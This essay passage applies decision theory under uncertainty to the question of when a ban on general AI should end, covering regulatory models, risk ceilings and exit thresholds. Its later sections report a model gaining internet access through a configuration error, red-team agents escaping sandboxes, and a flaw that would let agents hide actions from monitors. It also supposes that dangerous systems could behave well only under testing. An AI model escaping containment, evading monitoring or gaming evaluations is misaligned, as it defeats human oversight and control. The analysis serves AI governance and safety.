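The costs of a policy can be irreversible, as the OECD points out. A fishing fleet, for example, is of little use for anything but fishing. Waiting looks safe in the wilderness example because a planner who preserves a forest can still cut it down later, but the ban involves at least three losses that a government could not undo by lifting it.

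At the rate Bostrom uses, about 62 million people die during each year of waiting. Lifting the ban later won't help those whom only general AI would have saved. The 10 a year in the example represents this loss.

A ban can also become entrenched. An agency that enforces it will employ people whose jobs depend on it, and researchers who could have built general AI will move to other fields. For somebody who initially puts the chance of danger at 5%, a plan to wait two years is worth 51.5. Lifting the ban now would be better if there were more than about a 13% chance that the government would be unable to lift it after those two years, whatever the evidence.

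Waiting is less useful because rivals may build general AI in secret, and finding a danger prevents a catastrophe only if the ban holds. In the same example, lifting the ban now would be best if a secret project would cause the catastrophe anyway in more than about 37% of the cases where researchers found the danger. Secrecy could also create a danger that open development would have avoided. Even a 1% chance of this each year would make lifting the ban now better than waiting.

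This case for lifting the ban sooner assumes that doing so would not start a race. If it did, the chance of catastrophe from lifting the ban would also be above 5%, and waiting would look better again.

### How long would a range take to shrink?

A government without a single probability can't use the table above, but it can watch how its range changes. Under maxmin expected utility, with a range of 1% to 15%, it keeps the ban until the upper bound falls below 9.1%. If the upper bound shrinks continuously at a rate of 5% a year, this takes:

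ln(15% / 9.1%) / 0.05 ≈ 10 years

If the upper bound shrinks at 1% a year, it takes about 50 years to reach the threshold. If it doesn't shrink, or stops shrinking at 10%, the ban never ends. The values assigned to the outcomes matter as much as the rate. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000, the threshold is about 1%, and a bound that shrinks at 5% a year takes about 54 years to reach it.

Minimax regret would require no waiting here, because the midpoint of the range is already below 9.1%. If the range started at 1% to 30% and the lower bound stayed at 1%, the government would lift the ban after about 11 years under minimax regret and about 24 years under maxmin expected utility.

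These figures assume that safe general AI would still be worth 100 when the ban ended. If that value fell by 10 every year, as in the earlier example, the threshold would fall faster than the upper bound. A government using maxmin expected utility would then never lift the ban, because waiting would shrink the benefits too quickly for them to justify the remaining risk.

Reaching the threshold also doesn't settle when to stop waiting, because lifting the ban is then only as good as keeping it for ever. If the bound kept shrinking at the same rate, another year would raise the score of lifting by about 5, so waiting would still be worthwhile if the loss from a year's delay were smaller than that.

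A further difficulty is that the government can't count on future evidence being reassuring. If it already knows that whatever it learns over the next ten years will bring the upper bound down to 9.1%, it is hard to see why it shouldn't use 9.1% today. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), a paper on probability ranges, calls it contraction when a range narrows whatever the evidence turns out to be, and compares this to creating knowledge out of thin air.

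A government has more reason to expect the bound to fall steadily if the danger is shrinking because researchers are finding better ways to control AI. But if the research only measures a danger that isn't changing, some of the possible results must be bad, and the bound could rise.

### What could researchers learn under a ban?

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when they build or use more of it, and by waiting when they come to understand what they already have as time passes. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

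A complete ban on general AI leaves only learning by waiting. Researchers could still study narrow tools, look for faults in systems that existed before the ban, and work on theories of how an AI system comes to have its goals. Such work could raise or lower the estimate of danger. It could also make general AI safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of their model, in which a harmful technology can become beneficial over time. They assume that this change happens more slowly, if anything, once people have scaled the technology up, because large-scale harms are harder to deal with.

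The most useful evidence would probably come from general AI itself. Studying a narrow tool that has no plans of its own can't show whether a system with plans would resist human control. If the upper bound depends on that question, research on narrow tools may barely change it, and the ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it.

An exemption for contained prototypes would help, but some evidence requires both scale and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time. Someone might miss it after watching a weak system for ten years or a powerful one for a week. A government that wanted to rule out such effects would have to keep a powerful prototype running for years and rely on the containment throughout.

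### When evidence makes the range wider

More evidence can also leave a government less sure than before. Suppose experts agree that the chance of danger is exactly 8%. Lifting the ban then scores 12, so a government using maxmin expected utility would lift it. Before it does, a laboratory offers a free trial of a contained prototype. All anyone knows about the trial's accuracy is that it gives the right answer between 30% and 70% of the time. It could be worse than a coin toss because a dangerous system might recognise the trial and behave perfectly, while a safe one might make mistakes.

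The prototype behaves well. If the trial is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of danger from 8% to about 3.6%. If it is right only 30% of the time, good behaviour is evidence of danger, and the chance rises to about 16.9%. The government now puts the chance of danger between 3.6% and 16.9%. Lifting the ban scores about −86 at the upper bound, so the government keeps the ban.

If the prototype had behaved badly, the range would have been the same, because bad behaviour is reassuring if the trial is usually wrong. The government would therefore lift the ban if it ran no trial, but keep it if it ran one, whatever the result.

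Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* defines it as a case where the range after the evidence contains the range before it, whatever the result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with the familiar result that, for people with a single probability, free information is always worth having before a final decision. In this example, the government would give up as much as 12 to prevent the trial.

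A Bayesian would avoid the problem by settling on a single accuracy. If she thought 30% and 70% equally likely, they would average to 50%, so the trial's result wouldn't change her estimate of 8% and she would lift the ban. But the government might want to know that its decision now depends on whether dangerous systems could fool the laboratory, which didn't matter before the trial and which averaging hides.

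Dilation is easier to prevent than to reverse. Suppose that the laboratory first tries its methods on other systems, including some with deliberately planted faults, and shows that the trial is right between 60% and 95% of the time. Good behaviour then lowers the range to between 0.5% and 5.5%, and the government lifts the ban. Bad behaviour raises it to between about 12% and 62%, and the government keeps the ban. The trial now helps because everyone agrees which result is reassuring. But a dangerous general AI may be better at recognising a trial than the systems with planted faults are.

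### Would the government keep its promise?

In the example with the unreliable trial, the government also breaks its own plan. Before the trial, the best plan under maxmin expected utility is to lift the ban whatever the result, which scores 12. After the trial, however, the government keeps the ban. A company that had prepared for the announced date would find that the government had changed its mind because of a test it had promised to disregard.

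Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue from such reversals that avoiding unknown odds is irrational. They use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A ticket pays 10 if the ball drawn is one of the colours on it. Under maxmin expected utility, a ticket for red or yellow is worth 6.7, while a ticket for black or yellow is worth 3.3 because there might be no yellow balls.

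Now suppose that a player wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise chooses between red and black after hearing that it isn't yellow. She plans to choose red, which gives her the better ticket. But once she knows the ball isn't yellow, red might have no chance of winning, while black has at least one chance in three. So she switches to black and ends up with the black-or-yellow ticket, which she liked less. If she had paid a small fee for the option to choose red, she would have done better, whatever the ball's colour, by taking the black-or-yellow ticket without the fee.

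She could respond in several ways, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein find fault with each. If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can lose money for certain. If she does foresee it, she may refuse free information. If she can force herself to follow her plan, her later choice can depend on money she has already spent. In their example, she can pay to add a prize of 10 for yellow before she learns whether the ball is yellow. If this costs 3, she pays and then bets on red, but if it costs 4, she declines and then bets on black. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same choice in both cases, apart from the money already spent.

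They don't extend this criticism to Bewley's unanimity rule or to minimax regret, although minimax regret can lead to a similar reversal, as when a government runs a test and then ignores a passing result. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the strange results follow from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when people don't know the odds. This is a reasonable defence of a person who knows she will be tempted to change her plan and takes precautions, but it is less comforting to a company deciding whether to spend ten years preparing for the end of a ban.

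The government can avoid reversals by choosing its set of probabilities carefully. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that plans under maxmin expected utility stay consistent if and only if the set of probabilities is rectangular and the chooser updates each probability in it by Bayes' rule. Roughly, a set is rectangular if any probabilities it allows for the test results can be combined with any probabilities it allows for danger after each result.

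For the unreliable trial, the chance of danger could be 16.9% after either good or bad behaviour. A rectangular set has to include the case where it is 16.9% after both, which means a 16.9% chance of danger before the trial. The government would therefore have to start from a range of 3.6% to 16.9%, and it would keep the ban from the beginning. It would never break a promise, but only because it had given up the 8% estimate on which all its experts agreed. The right set also depends on which trials the government expects, so an unexpected trial could still lead it to break a promise.

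A promise to lift the ban later is therefore worth more if the government will have a reason to keep it. With the validated trial, the plan of lifting the ban only after good behaviour has a score of at least 23, which is better than lifting it now, and the government would want to follow the plan after either result. With an unvalidated trial, companies would be right to doubt the promise unless a law bound the government to it. But such a law would bind the government even if the trial revealed an unforeseen danger.

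### Free experiments up to a limit

So far, we have assumed that the government does its own learning. In practice, companies usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and they may gain more from success or lose less from failure than everyone else. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it can't know what a company will learn, how fast, or whether the company can learn anything at all.

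In their model, a company develops a technology step by step and can't undo a step. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the company privately updates its estimate of which as it goes along. It wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, whatever the evidence. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or limits, and judges each policy by its worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn.

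The best policy charges the company a fixed fee to take part, then lets it experiment without further charges until it reaches a hard quota, where it has to stop. Below the quota, extra charges would only distort the company's response to what it learns. A company that is more eager to experiment than the regulator will stop early only if it finds something that would have made the regulator stop too.

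The quota is there because a company that finds nothing wrong may still go ahead before society would want it to. Suppose a company gains 100 from safe general AI but would bear only 100 of the 1,000 lost in a catastrophe. It will go ahead if the chance of danger is below 50%, whereas society's threshold is 9.1%. The estimated chance of danger starts at 30%, and at each step a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of giving a warning. Each step without a warning lowers the estimate, but it takes 14 of them to bring it below 9.1%. Until then, the company has good reason to become more confident, but is still taking risks that society would refuse.

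Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that, in the worst case for a wide class of policies without a quota, bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the company going. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since years can pass without a disaster even if the technology is dangerous. A tax that rises steadily with each step doesn't solve the problem, because slightly stronger reassurance is enough to make the company pay it. A tax that rises steeply enough can work, and a hard quota is the extreme version of such a tax.

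The regulator should move the quota only when its own beliefs change. A company with strong evidence of safety will ask for a higher quota, but so will a company with weak evidence, so the request doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. If the company hands over test results that the regulator can check, the regulator can learn from them and adjust the quota. A regulator without the expertise to check them would have to leave the quota unchanged.

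Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products under supervision. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The ban is also a quota, set at the boundary between narrow tools and general AI. On this model, a long period without a disaster from narrow tools would not be enough to move the quota, unless the regulator had reason to think a danger would have appeared by then.

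### A speed limit

The 2024 model is mainly about learning by doing. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting, and the quota becomes an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far companies can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap by following the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Companies can go more slowly.

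In the simple case from the earlier table, the only two levels are the ban and general AI. A regulator that starts from a 5% chance of danger would keep the ban for two years and then lift it unless researchers had found a danger, so the speed limit would have the same effect. With more levels, the regulator could allow a somewhat more capable system each year and stop the increases if the evidence became worse.

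Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns privately and however much its interests differ from society's within the model's limits. A company that moves more slowly than the cap allows does no harm, because a company keener than society to proceed would hold back only if it expected to learn something that made caution worthwhile.

They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that also never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Other policies can fail because a company stalls or rushes to influence the next rule, or because the regulator learns that a case it had guarded against is impossible. The regulator may also lose interest in enforcing a rule once the technology has spread. With a speed limit, the regulator would choose the same cap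 again at every stage, so it doesn't need a law to bind it.

That would solve the problem of the broken promise, but only for a regulator that has a single probability for the danger. In both models, the regulator and the company start from the same estimate of the danger, and the regulator updates its own by Bayes' rule. It assumes the worst only about what the company might know or want. Two governments that started from 1% and 20% would set very different speed limits, and the proof doesn't help them agree. A regulator with a range of probabilities could face the reversals described above.

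The models also leave out secret projects. A cap restrains companies that the regulator can see, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. Gradual scaling also works best if smaller systems show some signs of the dangers of the next one. If the danger appeared suddenly at a certain level of ability, the regulator would learn little before that level and would face much the same decision there as it did with the original ban.

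Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems to have been premature. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that people have learned a great deal from building them. The learning is a fair argument against a complete ban. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence, because their own earlier model shows how a period without disasters can make people confident enough to continue when they should stop.

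## What exit thresholds can be written without an agreed probability?

A parliament that passes a ban could also write into the law what would end it. With the values in the running table, the rules lead to these conditions:

| Rule | What someone must show before the ban ends | Judgement that remains | Who would have to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing suffices, short of proof that general AI can't be dangerous | Which scenarios are realistic enough to count | Scientists who draw up the list of scenarios |
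| Maximin with a cut-off for tiny risks | The chance of danger is below the cut-off, for example 0.1% | Where to put the cut-off | The legislature |
| Minimax regret, with a test | The test misses fewer than 9.5% of dangerous systems, and the system passes | Whether the test's record on other systems applies to general AI | Evaluators independent of the developer |
| Maxmin expected utility, or the unanimity rule | The upper bound on the chance of danger is below 9.1% | Whose estimates count | Whoever appoints the expert panel |
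| Minimax regret, with a probability range and no test | The midpoint of the range is below 9.1% | Where both ends of the range lie | The same panel and whoever appoints it |
| Maxipok | Lifting the ban is less likely to end in catastrophe than keeping it | How often secret projects would succeed | Intelligence agencies and inspectors |
| Reversed burden of proof | The developer's system is safe to a stated standard | How much proof is enough | A regulator or a court |

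Both the 9.5% and the 9.1% fall to about 1% if the legislature counts a catastrophe as −10,000 instead of −1,000.

The miss rate is the easiest of these conditions to check, because a laboratory can count misses. If it plants faults in a series of systems, its test must catch 30 in a row for the laboratory to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 9.5%. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000, the required run rises to 314. A law could state such a number, and inspectors could check whether the laboratory had reached it, but they could not tell whether the result would carry over to general AI.

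Nobody can find the upper bound or midpoint of a probability range by counting. An agency can confirm that a panel reported a bound of 8%, but not that 8% is right, so a law with this kind of threshold would mostly have to regulate the panel.

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator can also do without an agreed number by making a promise that holds for every value it can't rule out. The economist Gan (2026) applies this idea in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to how much a month of safety research reduces the danger of later systems. He studies a regulator that slows development rather than banning it, but the policy he examines most closely begins with a year in which a company doesn't improve its most advanced system, so it resembles a short ban with a fixed end.

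Gan's regulator promises a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling caps the hazard, which is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control, given that it hasn't happened yet. The deadline caps how many months later any level of capability may arrive than it would have with development at full speed, because a rival country might otherwise overtake the one that slows down.

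His numerical example starts with an AI that can do all the work of software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. The hazard ceiling for three companies together is about 0.049 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in any one month.

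Gan then works out the least productive safety research that could keep both promises:

1. Without any safety research, the final system would have a hazard of about 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1. At this rate, catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.) That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. Gan estimates a productivity from forecasters' judgements, which he calls the fitted value. At that productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. With unrounded figures, the research takes at least 17.2 months.
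4. The regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

The general formula is:

Lowest workable productivity = ln(final hazard / ceiling) / (fastest learning per month × months available)

In the example this is ln(57) / (0.236 × 30), or about 0.57. Here 0.236 is the fastest monthly learning at the fitted productivity, on a scale where about 0.69 halves the hazard. A regulator that couldn't rule out half the fitted productivity would have to relax one of its promises. By the same formula, it could either raise the ceiling to at least 0.08 a month or allow a delay of more than 16 months.

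Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety research for 30 months, leaving none for building the system. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

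Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the lowest possible productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

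Better evidence would reduce what customers lose under the promises. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could let the company resume development after only seven and a half months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five years of services, and the risk of catastrophe would again be 8% if productivity was exactly the fitted value.

With the running table's values, 8% is just under the break-even probability. But the ceiling alone would allow a total risk of about 77% if the hazard stayed there for all 30 months. In Gan's simulation the total is much lower because the hazard comes close to the ceiling only near the end. A law that capped only the monthly hazard could therefore allow the probability of catastrophe to exceed 50%. Gan notes that a cap on the total hazard would limit this probability directly.

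Gan's guarantee resembles maximin only in how it handles the productivity of safety research. The regulator prepares for the lowest productivity it can't rule out, but treats each system's hazard as known. In the case of the ban, people disagree about the hazard. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final system's hazard would be only about 4.4 times the ceiling, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. Gan shows that the minimum doesn't change if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. But two governments that disagreed about the risk would then want different ceilings.

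The 18 months, the 75% and the year of delay are forecasters' judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. The group also guessed that good regulation could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would achieve this cut, which implies that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

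Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so nobody has established that its productivity is at least 0.69, 0.57 or any other number above zero. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator can't promise any ceiling below the final system's own hazard, which is the same position it was in under maximin. The result also assumes that lessons from early systems still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as systems became more capable, the learn-first policy would need higher productivity than the fitted value.

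A worldwide ban that held would remove the rival and so the reason for a deadline. The minimum time would then be 17.2 months divided by research productivity relative to the fitted value, or about 14 years if research is a tenth as productive. Governments could set the exit threshold at 5.8 halvings of the hazard and leave the date open, but they would need a way to measure a halving. Research might also be slower under a ban than in Gan's model, where the company learns from a system that can already do all software engineering. Researchers under the ban would have narrow tools and perhaps a contained prototype.

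### Settling for good enough

Some planners who face deep uncertainty decide what result would be good enough and then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of cases, instead of comparing options by their average or worst-case results. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011). "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for accepting a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one.

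Suppose again that the chance of danger is between 1% and 15%, and that a test with a 5% miss rate is available. This table gives the share of the range in which each option reaches a minimum expected value:

| Minimum acceptable value | Lift now | Test first | Keep the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| 70 | 12% | 46% | 0% |
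| 85 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Testing ranks first or ties for first unless the government demands a very good result. If no test is available, the minimum result the government demands determines whether it lifts the ban, even though it hasn't named a probability. It keeps the ban if the minimum is 0, but lifts it if the minimum is 10, or even 1, because keeping the ban never yields more than 0.

A limit on the risk itself is less sensitive to such small changes. Suppose the government accepts any option whose chance of catastrophe is at most 1% throughout the range. Lifting the ban immediately would exceed that limit almost everywhere in the range. Testing stays within it, because its risk is at most 15% × 5%, or 0.75%. Keeping the ban also stays within it if the ban holds, and the government could then choose testing for its benefits. This exit threshold is usable, although someone has to defend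 the 1%, the 15% and the 5%.

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad support a fixed minimum of this kind, with some reservations. Planners often count a result as good enough if its regret is small, partly because policymakers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad object that what counts as good enough then depends on which other options are on the list, as it did when a proposal to close chip factories led to a company losing its licence. They also argue that an outcome can be catastrophic even when no better one was available. For example, if the Earth became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero.

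One argument for looking for good enough options rather than the best one treats each probability in the range as a voter. Under an older rule, Starr's domain criterion, each voter backs only its favourite option. With no test available, lifting the ban gets the votes of 58% of the range and keeping it gets 42%. Suppose officials then draft two nearly identical plans for lifting the ban, one slightly better if the probability of danger is below 5% and the other if it is above. The plans get about 29% each, so keeping the ban wins with 42%. If each voter can instead approve every option that reaches a fixed minimum, the second plan takes no votes from the first.

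Robust satisficing also limits the influence of extreme estimates. A single expert who insists on 15% can keep the ban in place under maxmin expected utility, but under robust satisficing that expert would only widen the range a little and reduce the share of it in which lifting the ban is acceptable.

But Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule relies on hidden probabilities. Someone has to measure the set of cases in which an option works before calling it the widest. In the running table, keeping the ban avoids catastrophe in all three states, testing does so in two and lifting the ban now in one. Counting the states this way treats them as equally likely, as the principle of insufficient reason does. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is easier to answer when the rule is applied to a set of probabilities instead of states. If the evidence doesn't single out one correct probability,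 the share of those probabilities under which an option succeeds is not the probability of anything. But they admit that planners often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one to find.

For the 1% to 15% range, the objection doesn't change the choice. No option does worse as the chance of danger falls, so each one is acceptable across the whole range, only below some cut-off, or nowhere in the range. The option with the highest cut-off is acceptable in the most cases, however one measures them. This reasoning no longer holds if the ban itself might end in catastrophe. Lifting the ban and keeping it then fail in different cases, and somebody has to judge which set of cases is larger.

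Robust satisficing also has no track record to show whether it leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that planners developed these methods recently, for policies whose results will take decades or centuries to appear.

### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making around 2000. Analysts simulate each option in many possible futures and find the conditions in which it fails. They then change the option to cope with those conditions and search for futures in which it still fails.

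Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert settled on 1,611 combinations of assumptions as a manageable set of plausible futures. The combined policy did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of high climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy departed from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

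The first results can also suggest options that nobody had considered. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of a new arrangement of flood walls.

For the ban, analysts could vary the chance of danger, the miss rate, the benefits of narrow tools and the chance that a secret project succeeds. Varying only the first two in the running table is enough to produce thresholds. If the chance of danger is 15%, testing first has a positive expected value as long as the miss rate is below about 45%. If the chance of danger is 50%, the miss rate has to be below about 7.5%. An exit clause could likewise require a better test when experts consider general AI more dangerous.

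Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy". A government can use it to find out which disagreements affect the decision, but still has to choose. For example, if every expert's estimate was below 15% and the laboratory had shown a miss rate below 10%, the experts could agree, without settling the exact figures, that testing had a higher expected value than keeping the ban.

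Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap analysis starts with a best estimate. The analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option's value falls below an acceptable minimum, and prefers the option that tolerates the largest error. Suppose the best estimate of the danger is 5% and the minimum acceptable value is 10. Lifting the ban remains acceptable until the danger reaches about 8.2%, so it tolerates an error of about 3.2 percentage points. Testing with a 5% miss rate tolerates an error of about 47 percentage points. Keeping the ban never reaches the minimum.

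Critics object that info-gap examines only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong. The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose from 5% to 10% in a single round, which is more than the error that could be allowed for if lifting the ban is to remain acceptable. An analyst who began from 10% would find lifting unacceptable before allowing for any error. One critic, Moshe Sniedovich, also argues that info-gap is just maximin applied to values near the estimate. Ben-Haim replies that it isn't a worst-case analysis, because the analyst looks for a satisfactory result and doesn't need to know how bad things could get.

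Info-gap's defenders can add that people should want to know how wrong their best estimate could safely be. This is a good reason to use info-gap for testing, which remains acceptable up to a danger of about 52%. Info-gap is less helpful for deciding whether to lift the ban now, because governments with different starting estimates will get different answers, and those differences are why they wanted a rule.

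### Conditions people have proposed or used

Most actual proposals are less formal. The AI Futures Project gives the clearest number, suggesting as an example that the American government could forbid each leading AI company from incurring more than a 1% existential risk a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap.

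The group thought the United States could achieve a total risk of about 40% on its own while staying ahead of China, and it derived the 1% from that figure. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, the total comes to about 0.9% a month for each company. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with an American aviation rule that allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A company that stayed at the cap for five years would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe.

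The cap is closer to expected value than to the rules for unknown probabilities, because the government would average the estimates and one worried assessor would usually not be enough to stop a company. The cap also works like a fixed minimum in robust satisficing, since a company below the cap could go ahead however small the benefits were.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, that competent assessors might not exist and that a hostile government could misuse such subjective judgements. It therefore suggests taking simpler steps first, beginning with a pause that would end once the government had put in place measures that allowed training to resume. Officials could check this condition without estimating any probability, but it concerns only whether the regulator is ready, and the systems could still be dangerous.

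Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urge a treaty of unlimited duration. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument doesn't depend on ignorance of the odds, although an indefinite ban resembles a maximin policy. Expected value also favours the ban for someone who thinks that outcome almost certain. If better methods lowered the probability, that person would have to reconsider, whereas a government using maximin would not.

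The treaty's unlimited duration mainly determines what happens if governments can't agree. It stays in force until its members end it. Under the reauthorisation clauses that MacAskill and Assadi recommend, it would instead lapse unless they renewed it. Neither arrangement specifies what evidence should persuade governments to end or renew the treaty.

The 2025 public statement on superintelligence includes such a condition, requiring broad agreement among scientists that it will be safe and strong public support. The scientific requirement is close to the unanimity rule, because a large enough minority of worried scientists could keep the prohibition in place. Somebody would still have to decide how large that minority must be. The requirement of public support adds consent, which none of the formal rules includes.

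Other proposals focus on when to slow down. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to shift their resources if research crosses one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, says the company had become more concerned because its agents had been involved in an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might meet OpenAI's own threshold for critical cyber capability.

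A government can't simply use such a capability threshold in reverse to decide when to resume development. A model that can carry out serious cyberattacks will normally keep that ability, so its score won't fall below the threshold while researchers improve its safeguards. An exit threshold has to be based on something that can improve, such as the miss rate of a test or the number of ways out of a contained environment.

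OpenAI soon had to apply an exit condition of its own. In September 2026, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

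During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

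This condition most resembles a reversed burden of proof, because training stayed off until someone had shown that it was safe enough, but it matches none of the formal rules. OpenAI both supplied and judged the proof, and the promise, as the Associated Press reported it, didn't include a number that outsiders could check.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word for the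 repairs. This doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since these may not be the flaws that its own agents found during the pause.

An estimate of the remaining flaws would have been easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's confidence. Finding and fixing flaws doesn't show how many are left, but two teams can make a rough estimate by searching independently and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 10, and five appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 40. Together the teams found 25, so about 15 remain. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Still, a regulator could require the estimate to fall below a stated number before training resumed, and a third team could check the result.

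Someone would also have to decide who sets that number. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments should set the rules. In this case OpenAI decided for itself when to resume and disclosed the decision three weeks later.
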